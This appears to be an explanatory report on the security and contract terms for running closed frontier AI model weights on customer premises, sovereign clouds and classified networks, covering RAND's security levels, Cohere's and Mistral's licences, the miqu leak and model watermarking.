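# Security terms for closed frontier AI models run on customer premises, in sovereign clouds and on classified networks

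## What changes when closed model weights run outside the developer's own systems

A closed AI model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Customers normally use such a model by sending requests over the internet to servers that the developer or its cloud partner operates. Some customers cannot do this because the law or their own rules forbid them to send certain records to those servers, or because their networks have no link to the internet. Some developers now license closed models to these customers to run on a company's own servers, in a cloud under a particular state's law, or on a military's classified networks. The company or public body that holds such a licence is the licensee.

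The practice is recent for the most capable models. In spring 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that customers would be able to run on their own premises. Anthropic and OpenAI offered no such option for their latest models at the time, and firms that wanted to keep everything in house had to use openly published models such as Meta's Llama. A year later, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks.

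### Why a copy is enough

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money, data and expertise, but running one takes much less. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

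Weights are also a compact target because they are stored as files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which gives a defender some chance of noticing a copy being transferred out, but nobody can recall it afterwards.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers decides who may log in and who may send requests. It can log prompts and answers, check them for misuse and close accounts. When it learns that a certain phrasing defeats the model's safeguards, it can change the model or the filters around it for every customer at once, and it can retire old versions. The developer can do all this because it controls the machine. Once the weights sit on hardware that the licensee runs, the licensee's administrators create the accounts,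 hold the logs and install new versions. To withdraw a model, the developer has to ask the licensee to delete the files, and it may have no way to check that they have been deleted. Whoever controls the software can often also switch off the safety stack, meaning the classifiers and monitoring that a developer runs around a model, unless the developer has found a way to lock it in place.

The developer keeps some leverage, because a licensee that wants next year's model has a reason to stay on good terms. But this commercial pressure has no effect on someone who steals the weights.

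In April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its model Claude, the company has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Ramasamy had earlier stated for the company that staff cannot log in to a military system, cannot read what users type, and can supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic had an incentive to put the point strongly because it was fighting a Pentagon decision to label it a supply chain risk. Its claims also concern one deployment and do not establish what other developers can see elsewhere.

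### Four arrangements

The terms "on premises" and "in the cloud" are poor guides to who controls what. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the US military's cloud security rules. Its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) counts a commercial building as on-premises if defence personnel and defence security policies directly control the space. DISA's older *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) adopts the standard US definition of a private cloud, under which the customer, a third party or some combination of them may own, manage and operate the equipment. It helps to ask separately who owns the hardware, who administers it and who can read the weights.

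The simplest arrangement is self-hosted software, which the customer runs. In *Deployment Options*, the Canadian developer Cohere offers to install its models in a customer's private cloud account or on the customer's own machines. Cohere acknowledges that the private-cloud version takes more work to manage in return for tighter control.

A sealed vendor appliance also sits in the customer's building, but the vendor keeps control of what is inside it. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says customers can run Gemini on "your own hardware", provided that Google has certified the exact configuration. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* calls the same product "Google-managed hardware". Both descriptions can be true, because the customer can own hardware that Google manages. The weights run under confidential computing, which uses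 processor features to keep data and code encrypted in memory and shielded from the machine's operator.

In a sovereign cloud, a state or an operator subject to its law controls the data and infrastructure. The term "sovereign" specifies whose courts have authority over the operator, but not whether the model weights are on the operator's machines or, if they are, who can read them.

An accredited classified cloud is one that a government has formally approved for secret information. The provider may own the machines, but it must staff them on the government's conditions. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, cleared US citizens operate Azure Government Secret. Different companies may provide different layers of the service. In an example from DISA's 2016 guide, one firm's software runs on a second firm's infrastructure in a third firm's data centre.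 The rules apply to all three, and the firm that holds the defence contract is responsible for the whole service. A model developer may provide any of these layers or only supply a firm that does.

| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who administers it | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted software | The licensee, or a cloud company that rents machines to it | The licensee | The licensee's administrators, unless some technical protection stops them |
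| Sealed vendor appliance | Usually the licensee | The vendor, wholly or in large part | By design, not the licensee |
| Sovereign cloud | The state, a local operator or a foreign cloud company | An operator under that state's law | Varies with the contract; the operator, if unprotected weights are on its machines |
| Accredited classified cloud | A cloud provider or the government | Cleared staff of either | Whoever administers the machines; the developer only if it has cleared staff there |

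The last column is mostly inference, because vendors say much more about who can see the customer's data than about who can see the weights. The entries are based on the premise that a person with full administrative rights over a machine can generally copy what is on it, except where a vendor claims to prevent this.

### Custody, use and verification

Contracts can make up for some of the lost control through three kinds of term. A custody term governs the files. For example, it may require the licensee to keep the weights on named servers and destroy every copy when the contract ends. A use restriction governs what people do with the model. The War Department's announcement gives a very broad one, "lawful operational use", although the wording of the actual contract may be narrower or wider. A verification right gives the developer a way to check whether the licensee has kept its promises,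 such as a yearly visit by an auditor.

A licensee can use a model exactly as agreed and still have the weights stolen. Securing the weights also doesn't stop the licensee from using the model in forbidden ways, or reveal that it has done so. A developer worried about both risks therefore needs the licensee to promise to protect the weights and to follow the limits on use. Without verification, the developer will probably learn that either promise has been broken from press reports.

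Verification is where the parties' interests collide. The licensee's main worry is usually that the vendor will see its data; that is often why it wanted the model in house to begin with. The vendor's main worry is that the licensee, or someone inside the licensee, will walk off with the weights. NVIDIA, which sells the processors for Google's appliance, promises to satisfy both sides at once: nobody can view the customer's prompts, and the model's owner is safe from unauthorised access. For theft this is coherent, since the same shielded memory can in principle keep each party away from the other's secrets. (NVIDIA is describing its own product, so this is a claim about design and no evidence that the protection holds.)

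The promise not to see customers' queries makes misuse harder for the vendor to detect, because someone has to inspect queries to know whether a user is asking for help with a forbidden task. RAND's list of measures for protecting weights includes automated and manual monitoring of queries and a cap on requests per set of credentials, partly because an attacker who collects enough of a model's answers can imitate it. If the vendor may not see the queries, either the licensee monitors them and reports on itself, or nobody monitors them. Remote attestation, a signed statement from a processor about which hardware and software it is running, can prove that an approved filter is in place, but by itself it does not show what people are using the model for.

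Military customers are also reluctant to depend on software that a company can turn off in the middle of an operation. The developer regards this ability as a means of withdrawing the model, but to a commander it looks like a means of sabotage, and Anthropic went to court to deny having it. The features that would give the developer most assurance are therefore the ones these customers have most reason to refuse. More trust between the parties would only partly help, because an outsider could break in and use the same switch.

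### Air gaps and Impact Levels

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the internet or to the vendor, so information gets in and out only on physical media, if at all. An air gap does more than any other measure to protect the weights from hackers abroad, though RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks and portable devices planted by hand among the known methods of attack. It also does the most to hide the licensee's conduct from the developer, who can't receive usage reports or send a command to stop the model.

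US classified clouds are closed in a slightly different sense. The Defense Department grades clouds by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. In DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, Level 2 is for information the department has approved for public release, Level 4 for controlled unclassified information, Level 5 for controlled information and national security systems, and Level 6 for classified information up to Secret. According to Microsoft's summary of Level 6, the provider must run dedicated infrastructure in facilities the government has approved for classified work. The cloud must be a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret material, so it is cut off from the public internet but still part of a network with many users. Tenants from outside the federal government must be physically separate,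 while software separation is sufficient between federal tenants.

None of the public documents cited here defines "Impact Level 7", so an outsider cannot check what a company has to do to qualify for it. The War Department's announcement of May 2026 says that the eight companies will deploy on both "IL6 and IL7". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. DISA's guides of 2016 and 2025 both stop at Secret and refer anything above it to other policies; the 2016 guide adds that the intelligence agencies have approved clouds of their own at those levels. An early version of the rules had a section headed "Beyond Level 6", but DISA deleted it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements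 Guide Revision History* (2016).

Impact Levels grade the government's information. They are not designed to measure how well a host would protect a developer's weights, although the weights do benefit from the guards, cleared staff and closed network.

### What theft by an insider or a state demands of a host

RAND's report on securing model weights draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most professional opportunists, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND addressed its measures to AI developers, but it named on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model, as one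 of the five environments in which weights need protection.

Insiders are the first difficulty for a licensee. SL2 does not address them, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. To reach SL3, a host has to store the weights centrally on dedicated machines and let even authorised staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. It also has to require more than one person's approval for sensitive operations, run a programme to detect insider threats and maintain two independent layers of security. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A company that installs a model on ordinary servers and gives administrators the usual full rights falls short of SL3, regardless of how good its firewall is.

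SL4 requires four independent layers, isolated storage, confidential computing where it is available, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. These limits rely on the weights being large files. For example, if the machines holding a terabyte of weights can send out only one megabit per second, a thief needs about 93 days to extract them all, while legitimate users can still receive some 20,000 words of text every second (the link speed is an illustration, not RAND's figure). RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work in practice. Self-hosting adds a simpler problem, because the licensee controls the limiter.

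SL5 calls for eight security layers, a completely isolated network and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented information. RAND judged in a 2024 report that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that serving live users was the part most in need of new research. A licensee's copy exists to serve live users. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to achieve SL5.

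*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the most detailed development of the top level so far. It was written for a task force that includes security staff from the large AI developers and wants SL5 to be attainable by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. It proposes an air-gapped network containing separate "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, where only signed code may run and the physical connection has too little bandwidth for the weights to be smuggled out. Staff would go through five tiers of vetting, though Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help. The draft also notes that the threat models for commercial AI processors exclude physical attack,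 which matters a good deal for an appliance in a customer's building because the customer has full physical access to it. The draft is mainly about a developer guarding its own research, so a licensee would be attempting all this without the developer's staff or budget.

Each licensed site that holds its own copy of the weights also raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy. RAND warns that a thief can target a less secure copy however well the organisation guards the others. If ten sites each have an independent 2 per cent risk of theft in a year, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is about 18 per cent.

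How a classified cloud would score on this scale is an open question. RAND's many requirements for SL4 include compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government baseline for cloud security. DISA requires the same baseline for Secret information, so a Level 6 cloud meets that SL4 requirement. But Level 6 covers information only up to Secret, which is below the Top Secret standard that RAND sets for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map Level 6 onto SL5 in a later revision of their draft.

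## Cohere: a published licence for self-hosted models

Many contracts for running a closed model on a customer's own machines are secret, but Cohere publishes its Client License Agreement, last updated on 20 July 2026. The agreement covers Cohere's language models and the applications it sells with them, including North, a platform for AI agents, and Compass, a search tool. The client runs these products in a "Client Environment", meaning on-premises machines or a private cloud that the client owns or controls.

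### Who has to accept it

The licence applies only to clients who get Cohere's products through a reseller or already installed on a reseller's product. They accept the terms by starting to use the software. OpenText (2026), a Canadian data-management company, announced a reselling arrangement with Cohere in September and plans to offer Cohere-supported systems on its clients' premises as well as in its own cloud. Clients who run the systems on their own premises would presumably have to accept this licence.

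The client also has an agreement with the reseller that sets out what it has bought and at what price. Those agreements are private, and some may contain security conditions that the public licence lacks.

Cohere has published no equivalent for customers who buy self-hosted models directly. In August 2026 its page of legal terms listed a contract for models on Cohere's own servers and others for models that cloud companies host, but none for these customers. In its documentation for the model Command A+, Cohere (2026) refers to limits in "commercial agreements with customers", which include its usage policy, so direct customers probably sign individual contracts. A bank or ministry with bargaining power may have negotiated easier terms than a reseller's client gets, but Cohere may equally have asked it for stricter security.

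Cohere can change the public licence on its own by posting new text on its website.

### What the client promises about the weights

The main custody term, section 3(a), makes the client "solely responsible" for its environment and that environment's security. The clause assigns blame for a break-in but doesn't specify any precautions the client must take.

Section 8 comes closer to a duty of care. It treats Cohere's products as confidential information, which the client must "protect and keep confidential" and may disclose only when legally required. The weights are part of the product, so a client that let a copy leak would probably be in breach.

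The client may use the products only for its internal business, through its own employees and contractors. Section 2 forbids the client to distribute, resell, sub-license, decompile or reverse engineer them. It also forbids use from Belarus, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and Cohere can add other places by notifying the client. Section 13(d) also forbids exporting or transferring the products to those places, to anyone under sanctions, or for an end use that export laws prohibit. An employee who took a laptop containing the weights to Shanghai could therefore put the client in breach, even if nobody there copied them.

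Section 2(d) also bans modifying the products. Yet Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* lists fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the customer's own data, as a benefit of self-hosting. Customers who want to fine-tune presumably get permission in their agreement with the reseller.

When the licence ends, the client must stop using the products at once and delete them from its environment within five calendar days. If Cohere asks, the client must also certify that it has done so (section 11(e)). The certificate is the client's own statement, so it doesn't show whether a backup has survived, though Cohere could rely on it in court if it turned out to be false. The deletion clause doesn't mention fine-tuned versions, which are new sets of weights derived from Cohere's.

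The public text of the licence omits several terms that a developer worried about theft might want. It doesn't require the client to meet any named security standard, encrypt the weights, keep them on particular servers, limit the number of copies or tell Cohere if someone steals the weights. It also has nothing like RAND's measures against insiders, such as requiring a second person to approve sensitive operations.

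For North, the licence also requires the client to use an environment that meets Cohere's "minimum requirements", which Cohere gives to the client but does not include in the licence. These could contain security rules or be purely technical. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, customers who host its models receive specific requirements for processors, systems, software and drivers, but that list does not include security.

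Cohere imposes more explicit duties on customers who never hold the weights than on those who host the models themselves. The *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) covers models run on Cohere's own servers. A separate contract, which Cohere (2026) updated two days after the self-hosting licence, covers models accessed through a cloud company's marketplace.

| | Self-hosting licence | Hosted service | Cloud marketplace |
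|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The client | Cohere | The cloud company |
| How the customer must protect Cohere's confidential information | "Protect and keep confidential" | Reasonable precautions, at least as strict as for its own | Industry-standard precautions, at least as strict as for its own |
| Which breaches the customer must report | None | Breaches by its users, and any suspected unauthorised use | Breaches by its users |
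| Whose liability has a general cap | Cohere's | Both parties' | Cohere's |

The gap may be an accident of drafting. The other two contracts contain the usual language protecting each party's secrets from the other, while the self-hosting licence protects only one party's. Cohere may also think of theft mainly as a danger to its own systems. Its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (Cohere, 2025) lists model theft among the risks of preparing data and training a model, but not among the risks of deployment. It also describes especially strict limits on Cohere staff's access to unreleased weights.

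### Licence keys and containers

Cohere delivers its models as container images, files that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Each image holds the model and the software that receives requests and produces answers. A new customer gets a licence key and a list of the images it may download.

Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* gives the steps for installing a model. The customer's administrator opens the firewall to a download server belonging to Replicated, a software-distribution company, and enters the licence key as both username and password. After the download, the administrator can "re-tag and replicate this image anywhere you want", including onto a network with no outside connection. The administrator then starts the model with one more command.

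The key therefore controls downloading, and nothing in Cohere's public instructions suggests that it also controls running. In Cohere's *AWS Private Deployment Guide (EC2 and EKS)*, a worked example on rented Amazon machines, the administrator needs the key to fetch the image but not to start it. According to Cohere's usage guide, programs that query a privately hosted model leave the access key field blank. Cohere seems to leave any control over who may query the model to the customer.

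The software may still perform some check that the instructions leave out. Section 11(b) of the licence allows Cohere to include "measures designed to verify or prevent unauthorized or illegal use", though the public installation guides don't describe any.

Cohere keeps very little of this control behind an air gap. It can presumably cancel a customer's key, which would stop the customer from downloading new copies or updates, but an image already inside would keep running. As far as the instructions show, the image would also run on someone else's machine with suitable processors. An expiry date built into the software could work without a connection, although an administrator might defeat it by turning back the machine's clock. Cohere presents the isolation as an advantage, telling customers that the model can be "fully network-isolated".

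The client also decides when to update. The reseller may refuse support if the client falls more than two updates behind, but the licence does not require the client to install the newer version. The client can therefore keep running an old model after outsiders have learned to bypass its safeguards.

### Reports and audits

Section 5 requires the client to complete a usage report on Cohere's form for each installation. The agreement doesn't specify how often. The form must not require confidential information from the client's prompts or the model's answers.

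The extra terms for North suggest that billing is a large part of the purpose of usage reports. Some clients buy North by the number of tokens it may process per minute, and a usage report can serve as evidence that a client has exceeded its allowance and owes a further fee. RAND recommends a cap on requests, but Cohere's allowance lets a client who is willing to pay keep collecting answers. Section 2(b) forbids using the answers to train a competing model, but a report on volume would give Cohere only a hint that this was happening.

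The right to audit is stronger. Cohere, the reseller or an independent auditor Cohere chooses may inspect the client's use of the products on ten days' written notice. The auditors must come during business hours and avoid unreasonable disruption, and the client must give them reasonable help and information. The auditors may check compliance with the whole agreement, which seems broad enough to include confidentiality. They could reasonably ask which servers hold the model and who has administrator rights on them.

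Cohere can audit the client until one year after the licence ends, so it can check the client's servers and backups against a deletion certificate. But ten days' notice gives a dishonest client time to hide any remaining copies, and no auditor can search every drive an employee might own.

Cohere has a broader legal right to check for misuse than it can usually exercise in practice. Section 4(c) lets Cohere access and store what the client enters into the models, partly to check that the client is following the usage policy. But Cohere states in its framework that it has no access to customers' data or computing environments in private deployments, and it treats monitoring there as the customer's responsibility. An auditor might invoke the right during a visit, but in ordinary operation no prompts reach Cohere. Cohere says customers run its models in their own environments in most cases,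 so it usually lacks this access.

### An employee copies the weights

Suppose an administrator at a client company copies a closed model onto a portable drive and takes it home. If the model were the size of Command A+, with 218 billion parameters stored at four bits each, its weights would take up about 109 gigabytes. A drive with an illustrative write speed of 500 megabytes per second could store them in under four minutes. The thief wouldn't need a data centre to run the model, since Cohere lists a single top-end NVIDIA processor, or two of the previous generation, as enough for Command A+ in this compressed form.

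The client may not notice the theft, and the public licence doesn't require it to report one. Suppose Cohere hears a rumour and emails an audit notice the same day (day 0). The audit can start on day 10. If the auditors find proof and Cohere sends a notice of breach that day, the client has fourteen days, until day 24, to correct the breach. Cohere can then terminate the licence, and the client must delete its copies by day 29 and certify the deletion if Cohere asks.

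A real audit would take more than an afternoon. If Cohere already had good evidence, it could skip the audit, terminate on day 14 and expect deletion by day 19. It could also suspend the client's access immediately if it determined that the client had broken section 2 or used the products without authority, but suspension would have little effect on a model that runs without any contact with Cohere.

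None of these steps recovers the drive. Cohere can audit the client's use of the model, end the client's right to use it and have it deleted from the client's environment, but the employee would still have the copy at home. The employee could also have put it online on the first evening, as someone at a customer of the French developer Mistral did with one of its models. To prevent the copying, a developer needs something like the hardware protection in Google's appliance.

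The fourteen-day period to correct a breach is also poorly suited to theft. The client can dismiss the employee and tighten access to its servers, but it can't undo the copying. Cohere's marketplace contract allows immediate termination for a breach that can't be corrected. The self-hosting licence has no such exception, so Cohere still has to wait the fourteen days.

It's also debatable whether the client has broken the agreement. Section 2 forbids the client to distribute the products or "permit" a user to do so, and it is hard to argue that a company permits a theft it doesn't know about. Cohere would have a stronger claim under the duty of confidentiality in section 8, which has no exception for clients who took reasonable care. Section 3(c) might also help, because it makes the client responsible for unauthorised access with its login credentials. The hosted-service contract makes each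 party responsible for breaches of confidentiality by its own personnel. The self-hosting licence has no such provision, though one would have settled much of the argument.

### Injunctions and damages

Cohere's remaining remedies are in the courts. Ontario law governs the licence, which requires lawsuits to be heard in Toronto but lets Cohere seek an injunction in any appropriate jurisdiction to protect its intellectual property or confidential information. A judge could order the employee to hand over the drive if Cohere can identify the employee and the court has jurisdiction over them. The order would achieve much less once strangers had downloaded the file.

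The rules on damages favour Cohere. It excludes its own liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and caps its liability for other losses at what the client paid for the product concerned in the previous twelve months. The client gets neither protection. A client that pays $200,000 a year for a product can recover at most $200,000 if Cohere breaks the agreement, but the licence sets no upper limit on Cohere's claim if the client lets a closed model leak. The client must also cover Cohere's losses when a third party sues over the client's breach.

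Unlimited liability gives a client a good reason to guard the weights, perhaps a better one than the prospect of an audit. It is less useful for compensating Cohere, which would have to prove both the breach and the amount of its loss. Many clients also could not pay what it cost to train the model.

### Models that anyone can download

Cohere has published the weights of some of its models, so there is little left to steal. Cohere (2026) released Command A+ in May under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for profit. Cohere's *Model Card for Command A+* (2026) gives the public version the same identifier as the version Cohere offers through its own service, so the two are apparently the same model. Cohere's *North Mini Code* describes a smaller, 30-billion-parameter coding model that is also open source.

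Anyone can lawfully download Command A+ for free, so an employee who copied it from a client's server would gain nothing extra except perhaps Cohere's packaging, and Cohere would struggle to prove a loss. The public release also weakens the use restrictions, because a client that wants to train a competing model on Command A+'s answers can probably download the public version and do so under the Apache licence. Cohere mainly sells such a client the applications, the maintained containers and protection against some copyright claims.

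Other models may fall in between. Cohere's research arm has a licence for published material that permits only non-commercial use, though the licence doesn't name the models it covers. Anyone could copy a model released on those terms, but a business that wanted to use it commercially would still need a contract with Cohere. The self-hosting licence would then protect Cohere's revenue, even though the weights were public.

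Cohere's product list also includes Embed and Rerank, which customers use to search their documents, but it does not show whether these models' weights are public. The custody terms matter most for any model that Cohere has kept closed. A version of Command A+ that a client has fine-tuned on its own records would also be worth stealing, but the client probably has more to lose than Cohere, since the new weights may reveal information about those records.

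## Mistral: a customer's leak and the terms for self-deployment

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, has already had a model stolen by a customer's employee, the kind of theft imagined for Cohere. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models and keeps others closed. Early on, it gave an unpublished model to a few customers, and an employee of one of them put a copy online. Mistral's current contracts require customers to report such leaks and state that a customer's copy may carry a hidden mark.

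### The miqu leak

VentureBeat reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on or about 28 January 2024. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day.

In *miqu-1-70b*, the uploader, miqudev, offered three versions of the model, at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. All three were quantised, meaning they stored each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, so the largest file kept roughly 5.6 bits per weight. The model still worked well, coming close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, on one public test. A commenter on Hugging Face ran it on a rented server that cost $30 a month.

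The upload didn't name the developer, but miqudev's description of the model, *miqu 70b*, gave the prompt format (the markers that separate a user's question from the model's answer) as "Mistral". Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

One user found that the model's answers matched those of Mistral Medium, a closed Mistral model, even in Russian, according to Dataconomy (2024). Another measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a sample of text, and concluded that miqu behaved like a fine-tuned Llama 2. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* reports a score below 4 for miqu, close to that of Meta's openly published Llama 2 70B, and about 5.5 for Meta's Code Llama 70B. None of this was proof, since anyone can copy a prompt format and two models trained on similar text can give similar answers. Some users suspected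 Mistral of leaking the model as a publicity stunt.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X on 31 January, in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". He said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. The users had therefore correctly identified both the developer and the model on which the leaked one was based.

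Mistral reacted mildly. Mensch proposed an edit to the model's description page, titled *Might consider attribution*, instead of asking Hugging Face to take the files down. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to remove the model, and all three files were still on the site ten months later. Removing them would probably have achieved little, because users had already converted the model back to 16 bits and posted their own copies. Mistral also had less reason to worry about an old model when it had better ones on the way.

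Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee. Mistral has not published the customer's contract, and there is no public record of a contractual sanction, a lawsuit or any punishment of the employee. The phrase "quite openly" suggests that early customers received the model under light restrictions, but this is a guess based on two words. It is also unclear how Mistral identified the customer. It may have used the watermark, or the customer may have admitted the leak.

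### How a mark identifies the customer

To trace a leak to a particular customer, a vendor has to give each customer a slightly different model. One way is to encode the customer's identity in tiny changes to many of the weights. Reading this mark requires both a secret key and the leaked file. Another way is to train each copy to give unusual answers to a list of secret questions. The vendor can then test a suspect model by asking it those questions over the internet, without access to the file.

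A vendor that planted no identifying mark in its model can still run a fingerprint test. It compares the suspect model's weights or answers with those of its own model to see whether one derives from the other, which is roughly what users did with miqu. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed a rigorous version in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Their tests still worked when one model in a pair had been trained much further. If every customer received identical weights, however, such a test can show that a model is Mistral's but not which customer's copy leaked.

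Evidence from secret questions is stronger the less often an unmarked model gives the planted answers by chance. Suppose a vendor plants 20 questions in each customer's copy, and an unmarked model gives the planted answer to any one of them 10 per cent of the time. A thief fine-tunes a stolen copy, which erases half of the marks, so the model gives ten of the 20 planted answers. An unmarked model would give ten or more only about once in 140,000 tests. If the vendor has 200 customers and checks the suspect model against every customer's list, the chance of at least one false match rises to about one in 700. The vendor can reduce this risk by planting more questions.

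In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 question-and-answer pairs as fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, without making it less useful. Earlier schemes had managed about a hundredth as many. The researchers used plausible answers that the model would rarely give, and the fingerprints persisted after they fine-tuned the model on standard training data. A vendor needs many fingerprints because each use reveals a question, and because several customers could work together to evade detection.

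Compression particularly threatens watermarks in the weights, because rounding can erase tiny adjustments. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues could still read a complete watermark after removing 65 per cent of a network's parameters. But they used small image classifiers, and removing some weights isn't the same as rounding all of them, so the result is weak evidence about a quantised language model. A vendor can keep the first round of compression from damaging the watermark by adding it afterwards. One commenter on Hugging Face asked whether quantising had removed miqu's watermark, and another replied that Mistral had itself given partners a quantised version. If that is right, Mistral may have marked the compressed file.

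Marks fare much worse against someone trying to remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and a different group of colleagues attacked ten recent schemes and defeated all of them while keeping the models useful. A mark is therefore most likely to catch a leaker who is careless or doesn't know it is there.

All of these methods also work only if a copy surfaces. The miqu leaker advertised the model publicly, but a foreign intelligence service that stole one would probably run it on a closed network, where the vendor couldn't test it. And if a copy does match a customer's mark, the vendor can't tell from the match whether an employee, a contractor or a hacker was responsible.

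### What self-hosting customers accept

Mistral now publishes two sets of terms for customers who run its closed models on their own machines. Customers who buy directly sign an order form and accept Mistral's general Commercial Terms and a customer-infrastructure supplement that Mistral AI (2026) updated in March. Customers who buy through a cloud company or a reseller accept Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which took effect in May. Either kind of customer may have negotiated different terms privately.

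Under the partner terms, a customer may use the models for its internal business and build them into its own products. It may also customise them, which Cohere's public licence does not allow. It may not sell a model as a standalone product, try to extract its components or bypass its security mechanisms. The terms also forbid penetration testing of Mistral's products, so a customer might need permission before testing how easily someone could steal the weights.

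Partner customers who can access the weights, which Mistral calls "highly confidential", have an extra duty to protect them at least as strictly as their own confidential information of similar sensitivity. A bank with strict rules for its own secrets therefore has to apply them to the weights, but a careless firm could argue that much weaker precautions meet the standard. The confidentiality section does set a minimum, the care that a reasonable person would take, but Mistral doesn't require encryption, dedicated servers or a second person's approval for copying.

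These customers also acknowledge that Mistral uses measures "such as watermarking" to trace each model it provides. Mistral says the measures don't give it access to the customer's copy or data.

| | Direct customers | Customers of a cloud company or reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents to report | Any suspected or actual exposure of the weights, immediately | Any actual exposure of the weights, immediately; any incident that may expose confidential information, promptly |
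| Usage reports | Every quarter, if the subscription has a usage limit | None in Mistral's terms |
| Audits | Once a year, on ten business days' notice | Once a year, on thirty business days' notice, and only for resellers' customers who use their own machines |
| Auditor | Mistral or a firm it chooses | An outside firm that Mistral chooses |

Mistral's usage reports, like Cohere's, mainly serve billing, since they count units such as seats, pages or nodes. The audits go further, because the customer has to open its premises and computer systems. For direct customers, the audits cover the whole agreement. For resellers' customers, Mistral states a narrower purpose, which is to check the scope of the licence and the deletion of the model after the licence ends. Mistral could argue that the scope includes security, since the licence permits use only "in compliance with these Terms", but a customer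 could reasonably object to an inspection of its defences. Mistral's thirty business days is about six weeks, compared with Cohere's ten days.

If a partner customer commits a serious breach, Mistral can suspend its access at once, or give notice and terminate if the customer hasn't fixed the breach within 30 days. The customer then has seven days to destroy every copy on its machines and certify that it has done so. The destruction requirement explicitly covers customised versions, a point that Cohere's deletion clause leaves open.

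If a customer's employee repeated the miqu leak, Mistral would also have a better case under the partner terms than under terms like those in Cohere's licence. The partner terms require a customer to bind its employees to confidentiality in writing and to take reasonable steps to stop them from copying or disclosing the weights without permission. A court could ask whether the customer had taken those steps, without having to decide whether a company "permits" a theft it doesn't know about.

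Direct customers and resellers' customers may owe Mistral very different amounts after leaking a model. The partner terms put no limit on either side's liability for breaches of confidentiality. For direct customers, the Commercial Terms of September 2026 limit each party's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to extracts published by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors changes to contracts. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that an exception for breaches of confidentiality was removed in August, but software wrote that summary and no person checked it. If the summary is right and no other exception applies, a direct customer that pays €300,000 a year and leaks a model owes Mistral at most €300,000. A reseller's customer could owe the full loss. Mistral may have made the change mainly to limit what it owes customers when it leaks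 their data.

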